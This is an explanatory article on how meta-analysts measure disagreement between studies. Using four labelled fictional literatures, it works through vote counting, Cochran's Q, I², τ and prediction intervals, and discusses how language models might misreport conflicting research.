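# Teaching language models to report scientific disagreement the way meta-analysts measure heterogeneity

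## Why studies of the same question give different answers

People now ask language models about questions that researchers have studied many times, such as whether a drug eases back pain or whether smaller classes raise test scores. The studies often conflict. Suppose six small trials have tested a treatment, and two reported a statistically significant benefit while four did not. A treatment that works equally well everywhere can easily produce that pattern in small trials, so a model that answers "the evidence is mixed" may well be wrong.

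Meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, combines the results of separate studies into one estimate and measures how far they differ. Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, credits the name to Gene Glass in 1976 and traces the idea to work by Karl Pearson in 1904. Medicine relies on it heavily. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) list settling controversies between conflicting studies as one purpose of meta-analysis. They also warn that it can seriously mislead when reviewers neglect bias in the studies or variation between them.

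A language model gets information about studies in two ways. The first is training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, including abstracts, review articles and news reports about research. It retains a general impression of a field, but no list of trials that it could look up and weigh. The second is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model with the question. *HealthContradict* (2025) tests the second way by giving fairly small models health questions with documents that contradict each other and examining how the documents change the answer. Either way, the model mostly gets sentences about results, such as "significantly improved" or "no significant difference", which leave out much of what a meta-analyst would need. Models also tend to play down conflicts. In *Biomedical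 Evidence Conflicts* (2026), they classed about a third of the substantive conflicts between medical sources as merely apparent.

### Effect sizes, standard errors and pooling

An effect size measures how large a difference or association a study found. Researchers in medicine and psychology often use the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual patients' scores. A value of 0.30 means that treated patients did better, on average, by 0.30 standard deviations, and a value of zero means no difference.

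If a study had enrolled different patients from the same clinics, its result would have been somewhat higher or lower. The error due to which people happened to be in the study is called sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. For standardized mean differences of modest size, the standard error is close to √(2/n), where n is the number of patients in each group, so halving it takes four times as many patients. The standard error is about 0.25 with 32 patients per group, 0.05 with 800, and 0.01 with 20,000.

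Statistical significance depends on the size of the estimate relative to its standard error. By convention, a result is significant if a treatment with no effect would produce an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. This means the estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. That threshold is 0.49 for the small trial, which has a standard error of 0.25, and 0.098 for the trial with a standard error of 0.05. A result can therefore be non-significant because the treatment does nothing or because the trial was too small to detect a useful effect.

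Meta-analysts do not average the verdicts. They average the effect sizes, and give more weight to the more precise studies. In the standard method, which Deeks and colleagues set out, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum Y_i / SE_i^2}{\sum 1 / SE_i^2}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the effect size from study $i$ and $SE_i$ is its standard error. A study with a standard error of 0.05 gets 25 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.25. The pooled estimate has a smaller standard error than any single study. If all studies measure the same effect equally precisely, the pooled standard error is that of one study divided by the square root of the number of studies. Adding and subtracting 1.96 pooled standard errors from the pooled estimate gives the 95% confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty about the average effect.

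### What drives results apart

The simplest cause of disagreement is chance. Two trials of the same treatment in the same kind of patient will differ because of sampling error alone, and they may differ a lot if both are small. This problem also arises outside medicine and the social sciences. *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (Hedges, 1987) points out that physicists and psychologists use essentially identical methods to test whether a set of results is consistent.

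Sometimes a treatment really works better in one study than in another, for example because the patients are sicker, the dose is higher or the therapists are better trained. Each study then has its own true effect, which is the result it would have found with an unlimited number of patients like its own. Heterogeneity is the variation in these true effects. Adding patients to each trial shrinks sampling error towards zero but doesn't reduce heterogeneity.

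Bias can also make results differ, and it is harder to see. If the people who rate patients' symptoms know who received the drug, their hopes can inflate the result, and a trial that doesn't tell them will report a smaller effect even if the drug works equally well. Deeks and colleagues therefore separate clinical diversity (in patients, treatments and outcomes) from methodological diversity (in design, measurement and risk of bias). Both spread the results further than chance would, and meta-analysts measure the excess as heterogeneity in either case. Deeks and colleagues concede that telling the two apart is very difficult in practice, and that both are probably present most of the time. Bias can also affect a whole literature, when journals and researchers publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished (publication bias).

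Reviewers also create some disagreements themselves. Someone copying numbers out of a paper can confuse a standard error with a standard deviation, which is many times larger, and so make a study look far more or less precise than it was. The choice of scale can make results appear to disagree too. A treatment that halves the risk of infection everywhere prevents 10 cases per 100 patients on a ward where 20 in 100 would otherwise catch it, but only one per 100 on a ward where 2 in 100 would. These results differ tenfold when expressed as differences in risk but are the same when expressed as ratios.

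Finally, informed researchers can disagree about what the same numbers show. One may think an improvement of 0.30 on a symptom questionnaire is worth having, while another thinks it is too small for a patient to notice. They may also disagree about whether to accept studies that observed who took the drug, or only trials that assigned it at random. No statistic computed from the spread of the results will reveal this kind of expert dispute, because experts can be just as divided when six trials give almost identical results.

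### Four invented literatures

The four sets of results below are fictional. Each contains six trials of a treatment, with effects measured as standardized mean differences that average exactly 0.30.

| Literature | The six estimates | Standard error of each | Estimate needed for significance | Significant positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.34, 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 6 of 6 |
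| B | 0.60, 0.00, 0.45, 0.15, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 0.60, 0.00, 0.45, 0.15, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 5 of 6 |
| D | 0.28, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.34, 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6 of 6 |

B and C contain the same six estimates and differ only in precision. B's trials have about 32 patients per group, and C's have about 800. A and D also differ only in precision, and D's trials are enormous.

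The last column shows the result of vote counting, which means judging a literature by how many studies fall on each side. In the usual procedure, as Becker describes it, reviewers sort studies into those with significant results for the hypothesis, those with significant results against it and those with neither, then draw their conclusion from the largest category. By this rule, B looks like a failure, or at best a dispute, because four of its six trials "found nothing", while C looks nearly unanimous.

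If the true effect were 0.30 in every trial, a standard error of 0.25 would put about 95% of estimates between −0.19 and 0.79. All six of B's estimates fall in that range, so B's trials are small but show no sign of conflict. Pooled, they give 0.30 with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50, which is decent evidence of a benefit that four of the six trials failed to detect individually. With C's standard error of 0.05, about 95% of estimates should fall between 0.20 and 0.40, but none of C's six do. Sampling error alone does not explain why one trial found 0.60 and another found 0.00. A patient deciding whether to take the treatment would want to know which of those trials resembles her own situation, but "five out of six studies found a benefit" hides the difference between them. I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not account for, is higher for C than for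 B, although the vote count makes B's results look more divided.

The count also gives A and D the same perfect score, although D's trials are precise enough to show that even differences of a few hundredths are not entirely due to chance. Those differences may be too small to matter, but readers can't judge that from the count because it doesn't measure their size.

### Why counting votes fails

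Whether a result is significant depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study, and a count of significant results can't separate the two. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describe two studies that find an identical effect. Only one is large enough to reach significance, so one is counted as a benefit and the other as no benefit. In a worked example from *Why vote-counting is bad*, a statistics text, a "non-significant" study has a larger effect than a significant one. The three studies in that example agree closely, so each should have raised a reader's confidence, but a reader who counted votes would have lost confidence as the second and third came in.

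The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. In literature B, the trial that found 0.50 counts as significant and the one that found 0.45 does not, though they differ by only a fifth of a standard error. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism using p-values, the probabilities behind the 5% rule, since 0.049 counts as significant and 0.051 does not.

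These faults get worse as studies accumulate. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin proved this in 1980, in a paper on vote-counting methods that became the classic statistical objection to the practice. As Becker summarises their finding, "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions". The reason is statistical power, the probability that a study will give a significant result when the effect is real. As the number of studies grows, the proportion of significant ones approaches the power of a single study. If the rule asks for a majority and the power is below one half, the proportion settles below one half too, and more studies make the wrong verdict more certain. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, restate the theorem to say that the power of the vote count goes to zero when researchers combine many studies of moderate effects.

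In Literature B, the true effect is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.25, so a single trial has a power of about 22%. We can use that figure to calculate how often each method would detect the effect.

| Number of trials like those in B | Chance that a majority are significant | Chance that the pooled estimate is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.15% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | less than one in a million | over 99.9% |

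Despite the theorem, a vote count will give the right answer if the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate, as in A, because each study then has power above one half. But low power is fairly common in real research. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 papers on whether people who are more aware of their situation (pilots, for instance) perform better. The typical sample was 24 people, which gave a single test 41% power to detect the average correlation in those papers. An earlier review of this literature had used an unusual vote count that gave a paper full marks if at least one of its results was significant, so one significant result out of ten scored the same as ten out of ten. This method overstated the support for an effect, since a paper that reports several results has several chances to find a significant one, and nearly every paper scored close to the maximum.

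Counting is legitimate when papers report only whether the treated group did better or worse, with no effect size or standard error, because a reviewer then has nothing to pool. McKenzie and Brennan call counts of significant results "unacceptable" but allow a count of directions in this case, with a test of whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would likely produce. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, also defend more refined versions, but never as a substitute for available effect sizes. A count of directions cannot distinguish invented literatures B and C, because each has five positive estimates and one of exactly zero.

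Cook and Leviton, in *Reviewing the literature* (1980), replied to the meta-analysts that crude box counts are not intrinsic to traditional reviewing, and a careful reader can weigh a large trial above a small one without a formula. But careless counting is widespread, and people often do it without realising. McKenzie and Brennan find it in phrases such as "most studies found" and "3 of 10 studies showed improvement". Language models learn from prose full of such phrases and will often retrieve more of it. A model given only the verdicts of the six trials in B cannot work out that they agree, because that requires their estimates and standard errors.

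## Separating chance from real differences: Q and I²

Anyone with the estimates and standard errors can check whether a set of results differs by more than chance would explain. The usual method uses Cochran's Q, a statistic that William Cochran published in 1954.

### Cochran's Q

Each study's result lies some distance from the pooled estimate. To calculate Q, square that distance, divide it by the square of the study's standard error (its sampling variance), and add up the results for all the studies:

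$$Q = \sum \frac{(Y_i - \bar{Y})^2}{SE_i^2}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the pooled estimate. Because each squared distance is divided by the study's sampling variance, a study one standard error from the pooled estimate adds 1 to Q, and a study two standard errors away adds 4, whatever its size. In literature B, the trial that found 0.60 lies 0.30 above the pooled estimate and adds 0.30²/0.25² = 1.44. The six trials together give 4.88. Literature C has the same distances, but its sampling variance is 25 times smaller, so its Q is 25 times larger, at 122.

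To interpret these numbers we need to know what chance would produce. Suppose that all k studies share one true effect, θ. A study's squared distance from θ, divided by its sampling variance, then averages 1, because the sampling variance is by definition the average squared error. Over k studies the total averages k. But nobody knows θ, so Q uses distances from the pooled estimate, which comes from the same results and so lies closer to them than θ does. An identity gives the exact difference:

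$$\sum \frac{(Y_i - \theta)^2}{SE_i^2} = Q + \frac{(\bar{Y} - \theta)^2}{SE(\bar{Y})^2}$$

The left side averages k. The last term is the squared error of the pooled estimate divided by its sampling variance, so it averages 1. Q therefore averages k − 1, which is 5 for six studies.

Q varies around that average from one set of studies to another. If the studies share one effect, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value. With six studies, Q exceeds 11.07 by chance alone only 5% of the time.

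### From Q to I²

Q grows with the number of studies, so it is hard to compare between reviews. *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2003) gives two examples. In 135 trials comparing drop-out rates on two classes of antidepressant, Q was 179.9, when chance alone would give about 134. In eight trials of amantadine for preventing influenza, Q was 12.44, when chance alone would give about 7. The amantadine results disagree more relative to the number of trials, even though their Q is much smaller.

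Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson had introduced I² in 2002 to deal with this problem. It expresses the excess over k − 1 as a share of Q:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k - 1)}{Q}$$

If Q is below k − 1, the formula gives a negative number, so meta-analysts set I² to zero. The antidepressant trials have an I² of 26% and the amantadine trials 44%.

We can see why this is a share of the variation by supposing that every study has the same standard error and that the true effects vary with variance τ². The estimates then vary with variance τ² + SE², rather than SE² alone, and Q averages (k − 1)(τ² + SE²)/SE². Putting that average into the formula gives

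$$I^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

which is heterogeneity divided by heterogeneity plus sampling error.

For the four invented literatures, the results are as follows.

| Literature | Q (chance gives about 5) | Probability of a Q this large by chance | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.84 | 87% | 0% |
| B | 4.88 | 43% | 0% |
| C | 122 | less than one in a billion | 96% |
| D | 46 | about one in 100 million | 89% |

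These figures confirm that chance could easily have produced the scatter in B but not in C, where sampling error accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

### A share, not an amount

D has an I² of 89%, although its estimates run only from 0.26 to 0.34. Differences that small would rarely change a treatment decision. I² is high because the trials are so large that sampling error is even smaller than these differences.

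Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed the same thing with data from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. I² was 18.6% in the real trials. When they simulated trials 4, 16 and 64 times as large, with the same underlying heterogeneity, I² was 29.2%, 84.8% and 96.0%. Small trials often come first in a field and large ones later, so I² can rise over the years even if the true effects vary no more than before. A model comparing an old review with a new one might wrongly report this rise as growing disagreement.

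Higgins and Thompson (2002) said they didn't intend I² to be independent of the studies' precision, and they recommended the between-study variance for describing the amount of variation. Many readers missed this. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) describes I² as a measure of inconsistency, not heterogeneity. It roughly reflects how poorly the studies' confidence intervals overlap, and Higgins and López-López call it "wholly uninformative about variation in effect sizes". They cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence (how common a condition is), where the median I² was 96.9%. Prevalence surveys can be so large that even trivial differences between them produce a very high I².

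I² also does not depend on where zero lies. If we subtract 0.30 from every estimate in C, I² stays at 96%, but the average benefit disappears and half the trials now have estimates on the harmful side of zero.

Reviews often report only I² out of these statistics. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* that 72% of the meta-analyses they sampled reported I² and only 26% reported τ or τ². A language model that learns from reviews, or retrieves them, will often have the share of variation that comes from real differences but not the size of those differences.

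### The same trials can have several values of I²

The equation with τ² assumed that all studies were equally precise. Because real studies differ in precision, anyone using the equation has to choose a "typical" sampling variance, as well as one of several ways to estimate τ². These choices can change I² a great deal. Higgins and López-López tried different combinations on 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The usual method gave an I² of 92.1%, but the values ranged from 47.4% to 94.2%. For 19 studies of whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' IQ scores, the usual method gave 49.8%, and the values ranged from 9.8% to 76.1%.

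Some of these values are more defensible than others. Higgins and López-López compared formulas for the typical sampling variance in a simulation with a true I² of 20%. The formula implicit in the standard definition and the harmonic mean both gave the right I² on average, while the median, the arithmetic mean and a shortcut based on the raw variance of the estimates gave values about three percentage points too low. Each simulated meta-analysis had 1,000 studies, which made τ² easy to estimate, so the simulation doesn't show which estimate of τ² to use with 13 studies.

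Published I² values also depend on software. Until 2024, Cochrane's program RevMan offered only one estimator of τ², which always gives the same I² as the formula with Q. The default is now restricted maximum likelihood, which can give a slightly different answer. In one example in the Cochrane handbook, five studies have a Q of 9.87, which gives an I² of 59.5% by the formula, but the handbook reports 59.8%. If a model recalculates I² and gets a slightly different number from the review, it hasn't necessarily found an error.

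### Why zero does not prove agreement

The test based on Q often misses real heterogeneity when there are few studies. In the eight amantadine trials, the estimated reduction in the odds of influenza ranged from 16% to 93%, and some of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Yet the p-value was 0.09, which is not significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. Some reviewers use 0.10 instead to catch more cases, but this also produces more false alarms. When there are many studies, the test can detect heterogeneity too small to matter. The p-value for the 135 antidepressant trials was 0.005, but Higgins and colleagues judged that the inconsistency was slight and did not affect the review's conclusion.

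I² is calculated from Q, so it is just as uncertain when there are few studies. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (von Hippel, 2015) gives the distribution of Q for equally precise studies whose true effects vary, and we can apply it to six trials like those in B. Suppose their true effects had a standard deviation of 0.25, equal to the standard error of each trial. The treatment would then do almost nothing in some places and a great deal in others, and the true value of I² would be 50%. The Q test would detect this variation about 35% of the time, and the estimated I² would be exactly zero about 22% of the time.

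B's I² of zero is therefore weak evidence that its trials agree. By the same method, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 83%, so the trials may agree perfectly or may differ a lot. C's interval is much more informative, running from 89% to 99%, although C also has only six trials.

The I² estimate is also biased. When the studies share one effect, Q falls below k − 1 more than half the time, and I² is set to zero. Otherwise I² is positive, so its average is above the true value of zero. When heterogeneity is strong, the bias is usually downward. For seven studies, von Hippel calculated an average I² of 12% when the true value was zero and 52% when the true value was 80%. Many reviews include about seven studies or fewer.

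In *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals*, Thorlund, Imberger and colleagues (2012) recalculated I² for 16 large Cochrane meta-analyses in each year that new trials appeared. I² moved by more than 40 percentage points in ten of them, and for one hepatitis C treatment it started at 0% and ended at 80%. The estimates mostly stabilized once a meta-analysis had about 15 trials and 500 events (such as deaths or infections). The confidence intervals were much more reliable. In 13 of the 16 meta-analyses they contained the final value throughout, and in the other three they missed it only temporarily.

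This is a good argument for reporting the interval, as Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou recommended in *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* (2007). It also changes how we should read an I² of 0%, which Higgins and colleagues found in almost half of 509 Cochrane meta-analyses. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta-Analysis* (Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues, 2026) suggests describing heterogeneity in such cases as "not detectable" rather than "absent".

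### Low, moderate and high

In 2003, Higgins and colleagues tentatively attached the words low, moderate and high to I² values of 25%, 50% and 75%, and warned that a simple classification would not suit all circumstances. They had randomised trials in mind, but the labels spread well beyond them. Cochrane now gives a rougher guide, also for randomised trials:

| I² | Heterogeneity, according to Cochrane |
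|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | possibly unimportant |
| 30% to 60% | possibly moderate |
| 50% to 90% | possibly substantial |
| 75% to 100% | considerable |

The ranges overlap deliberately to discourage people from using them as cut-offs. Cochrane adds that the importance of a value depends on the size and direction of the effects and the strength of the evidence for heterogeneity. Even so, D's 89% counts as substantial or considerable heterogeneity in the table, which poorly describes six trials that differ by a few hundredths.

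Martí-Carvajal and Streiner (2026), in *Reinterpreting I2 Thresholds*, object that overlapping categories give one value two labels. They prefer to interpret I² according to the outcome, since 20% may deserve more investigation for deaths than for quality-of-life scores, though they acknowledge that their framework still needs empirical evaluation. Their paper also attributes to Cochrane a scale on which 25% to 75% is moderate and 50% or more is high, but the scale in the Cochrane handbook is different. Specialists can mix up the scales, so a model that finds "moderate heterogeneity" in an abstract can't safely turn the phrase back into a number.

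### An absolute version for odds ratios

One response to the dependence on study size is to replace sampling error in the formula with something that doesn't shrink as trials grow. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, propose this for the logarithm of the odds ratio, a common effect size for yes-or-no outcomes. (The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the untreated group.) They assume that each patient has an underlying continuous score, such as the severity of depression, and that doctors record a "yes" when the score passes a threshold. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, their variance on this scale is π²/3, or about 3.29, and the new measure is

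$$I_A^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

This measure compares the variation between studies with the variation between individual patients. For effects measured as standardized mean differences, its formula has 1 in place of π²/3. Yang and colleagues tried both formulas on five trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine in children and adolescents, which reported average symptom scores and the number of patients who responded. The results were similar, at 4.0% for the scores and 2.6% for the responses.

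The measure avoids the problem with D. If we apply the version for standardized mean differences to the invented literatures, D gets 0.08% and C gets 5.5%. But Yang and colleagues also suggest verbal grades that count everything up to 20% as low heterogeneity, including C, where one large trial found no benefit and another found a benefit of 0.60. C's value is low because patients differ so much from one another that even important differences between trials look small in comparison. At 20% on the odds ratio scale, the true odds ratios in most studies could lie anywhere from about a sixth of the typical one to six times as large. The formula may turn out to be useful, but the grades would lead a model to play down differences that matter.

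### What a model may infer from a reported I²

The limits described here follow from the mathematics, not from tests of language models. If a model retrieves an abstract that reports an I² of 92%, it may say that sampling error probably explains little of the variation between the results. It should not conclude from this figure alone that the effect varies widely, that the treatment fails in some places or that experts disagree. The figure is not the probability that the studies conflict, and it doesn't show whether the variation comes from bias or from real differences between patients. A model also shouldn't rank literatures by I², since it would then call D more divided than B.

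An I² of zero is stronger evidence of consistency when its confidence interval is narrow. Higgins and colleagues report an I² of 0% for deaths in 24 trials of human albumin in critically ill patients, with an interval from 0% to 17%. A model could fairly call those results consistent. For six trials like B's, it could say only that the results vary no more than chance would produce.

Abstracts often omit the interval for I², but a model with a calculator can usually work it out. When I² is above zero and comes from the standard formula, Q equals (k − 1)/(1 − I²), where k is the number of studies. Higgins and Thompson's method needs only Q and k to calculate the interval. An I² of 44% from eight trials implies a Q of 12.5 and an interval from 0% to 75%.

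## How far true effects spread: τ and the prediction interval

I² is only a proportion, but a patient choosing a treatment needs to know how much better or worse than average it might work in a clinic like hers. Meta-analysts measure this spread with τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, which has the same units as the effects.

To estimate τ they use the random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true effect:

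$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad Y_i \sim N(\theta_i, SE_i^2)$$

The true effect of study $i$, $\theta_i$, comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The study's estimate, $Y_i$, differs from $\theta_i$ by its sampling error. If τ is zero, all the studies share one true effect. Otherwise, μ is the average of differing true effects, and the treatment may not have exactly that effect at any clinic.

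In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) prefer to assume that the studies' true effects are exchangeable. This means that before seeing the results, we expect the effects to be similar but not identical, and we have no reason to expect any particular study's effect to be the largest. If half the trials used twice the dose, we would have a reason to expect larger effects in those trials, so the analysis should account for dose. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than random sampling from a larger population. Higgins and colleagues call it a misinterpretation to think the model requires random sampling, since researchers design each trial in the light of earlier ones.

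### Estimating τ

Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published the best-known estimate of τ² in 1986. It starts from Q:

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{Q - (k - 1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

The numerator is the same excess over k − 1 that appears in the formula for I². The denominator converts it into squared units of the effect. As with I², a negative result counts as zero.

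When all the standard errors are equal, the formula for τ² reduces to the variance of the estimates minus the sampling variance. The six estimates in literature C have a variance of 0.061. Sampling error accounts for 0.05², or 0.0025, of that, which leaves a τ² of 0.0585 and a τ of 0.24. The estimates in literature B have the same variance, but their sampling variance is 0.0625, slightly more than 0.061, so the estimated τ is zero.

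Other estimators, including restricted maximum likelihood, perform better in simulations. Deeks and colleagues report that the choice of estimator can substantially change the estimated heterogeneity but seldom changes the average effect much.

The model also changes each study's weight to 1/(SE² + τ²), which makes the weights more equal. With a τ of 0.24, a trial with a standard error of 0.05 counts about twice as much as one with a standard error of 0.25, rather than 25 times. The weights are more equal because even a huge trial measures the true effect in only one place. But this also lets small trials with exaggerated results pull the average further towards them.

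### From τ to a prediction interval

A τ of 0.24 could describe effects that run from a small benefit to a large one, or from harm to benefit, depending on the average. If we knew both μ and τ exactly, 95% of the true effects would lie within 1.96τ of μ. For C that range is −0.17 to 0.77. But six trials determine neither number exactly, and the 95% prediction interval allows for this:

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-1} \times \sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + SE(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

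The true effect in a new setting differs from μ, with variance τ². Our estimate of μ also has error, with variance SE(μ)². The two errors are independent, so their variances add. Because τ is estimated too, the multiplier comes from the t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With six studies (5 degrees of freedom), the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96.

Higgins and colleagues used k − 2 degrees of freedom when they proposed the interval in 2009. Statisticians working on the confidence interval had suggested anything from k − 4 to k − 1, and k − 2 was a compromise that still worked with three studies. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, call it an ad hoc modification. The Cochrane handbook now uses k − 1. The advantage, as Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond prediction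 intervals in meta-analysis*, is that the prediction and confidence intervals coincide when the estimated τ is zero, provided both use the same multiplier. With k − 2, B's prediction interval would be 0.02 to 0.58, wider than its confidence interval even though its estimated τ is zero.

The results for the invented literatures, with a multiplier of 2.57 for both intervals, are as follows.

| Literature | Average effect | τ | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
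|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.56 | 0.04 to 0.56 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.56 | −0.37 to 0.97 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

(B's confidence interval is wider than the 0.10 to 0.50 given earlier, which used 1.96.)

B and C have the same average and the same confidence interval, so an abstract that reported only those numbers would describe them identically. The average is uncertain in B because the trials are small, and in C because the trials found different effects. Their prediction intervals are very different, and C's means that a patient has to allow for the possibility that the treatment does nothing for people like her. D's prediction interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38, and an effect anywhere in that range would probably lead to the same decision, so the disagreement among its trials may matter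 less than its I² of 89% suggests.

Higgins and colleagues made the same point with a real example. They took eight trials of human albumin with no detectable heterogeneity and constructed 80 artificial studies with widely varying results but the same overall average and standard error. Adding studies narrows the confidence interval however much the effects vary. If C had 60 trials instead of six, with the same spread, its confidence interval would shrink to 0.24–0.36, but its prediction interval would still run from −0.19 to 0.79.

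A low I² can also go with a wide prediction interval. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies comparing people with eating disorders and healthy people on a test of switching between tasks. I² was only 22%, and the average difference was clearly above zero, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.53, but the prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. In the eight amantadine trials, the test for heterogeneity was not significant. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) gives these trials an average odds ratio of 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53. The prediction interval runs from 0.11, a very large reduction in influenza, to 1.04, which is no reduction.

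The prediction interval is for the true effect in a new setting. A new trial's published result will vary more widely because it also has sampling error. For a new trial in C's field with 32 patients per group, the range for the published result is −0.63 to 1.23. If a small new trial's result falls outside the prediction interval, a language model shouldn't conclude that the trial contradicts the earlier ones.

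### Shares of benefit and harm

An interval that includes both benefit and harm doesn't show which is more likely. Siemens and colleagues therefore propose choosing thresholds for a benefit or harm large enough to matter, then calculating the share of comparable studies expected to fall beyond each one. The calculation uses the same t distribution as the prediction interval. They applied the method to two Cochrane reviews.

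One review covers 16 studies of midwife continuity of care, in which the same midwife or small team looks after a woman through pregnancy and birth. Its outcome is the risk ratio for caesarean section, which is the risk with this kind of care divided by the risk with other kinds. The other review covers 22 studies of exercise-based rehabilitation for heart failure. Its outcome is the difference in points on a quality-of-life questionnaire scored from 0 to 105, where lower scores are better.

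| | Midwife care | Cardiac rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.91 | −7.39 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.84 to 0.99 | −10.30 to −4.47 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.74 to 1.12 | −19.95 to 5.18 |
| Threshold for benefit | 0.80 or lower | −5 or lower |
| Threshold for harm | 1.25 or higher | 5 or higher |
| Expected share with benefit | 9.4% | 65.2% |
| Expected share with harm | 0.2% | 2.6% |
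| Expected share in between | 90.4% | 32.2% |

Both averages are statistically significant, so a vote count would not distinguish between them. Midwife care would reduce caesareans by a relevant amount in fewer than one setting in ten, while rehabilitation would help in about two-thirds. Neither is likely to do relevant harm. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds for a relevant effect, and Siemens and colleagues concede that their thresholds for caesareans are somewhat arbitrary.

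The expected shares of settings with benefit and harm also depend on τ, which is quite uncertain even with 22 studies. The estimated τ² for rehabilitation is 34.3, with a confidence interval from 12.5 to 77.1. At the lower limit, the expected share with benefit is 73.6% and the share with harm is 0.1%. At the upper limit, they are 60.6% and 9.1%. A model could safely report that most settings should see a worthwhile benefit, but not that 2.6% will see harm.

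For the invented literatures, we count an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction as relevant. C then has an expected 64% of settings with relevant benefit and 6% with relevant harm, and D has 99% with relevant benefit. B gets 81%, but its estimated τ is zero, so the treatment should work equally well everywhere, and either every setting passes the threshold or none does. The 81% reflects uncertainty about the average effect, which the formula mixes with real variation between settings.

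### Too few studies

In principle, a 95% prediction interval contains the true effect in a new, comparable study 95% of the time. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, tested the k − 2 version by simulating 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many combinations of study number, study size and heterogeneity. When τ² was ten times the sampling variance and the studies were equally large, the interval performed well with five or more studies. When τ² equalled the sampling variance, it contained the new effect 93% of the time with five studies, 89% with seven, 88% with ten and 95% with 100. Coverage probably falls at first because the multiplier shrinks faster than the estimate of τ improves.

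Partlett and Riley conclude that the method is valid when I² is above 30% and the studies are similar in size. That conclusion seems generous, because the average I² was over 40% in the simulations where coverage was 88% and 89%. Deeks and colleagues cite this work when they encourage prediction intervals for five or more studies, but warn that intervals from few studies can be "spuriously wide or spuriously narrow".

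Earlier simulations had counted how often a prediction interval contained one new effect. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) instead calculated what share of all the true effects each interval covered, in 3,024 simulated scenarios. A method that Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa had developed to allow for the uncertainty in τ covered about 95% on average, even with three to five studies. But in one scenario with five studies and strong heterogeneity, about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, a few covered only 20% to 60%, and hardly any covered close to 95%. The other methods showed the same pattern, and many missed 95% even on average.

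The 95% is therefore a method's average coverage over many meta-analyses, and a reader usually has just one. With few studies, that one interval is probably too wide, but it may be far too narrow. Intervals are often too narrow when the estimated τ is zero. Even with 30 studies, when heterogeneity was low, one common method produced a cluster of intervals that covered only about 40% of the true effects.

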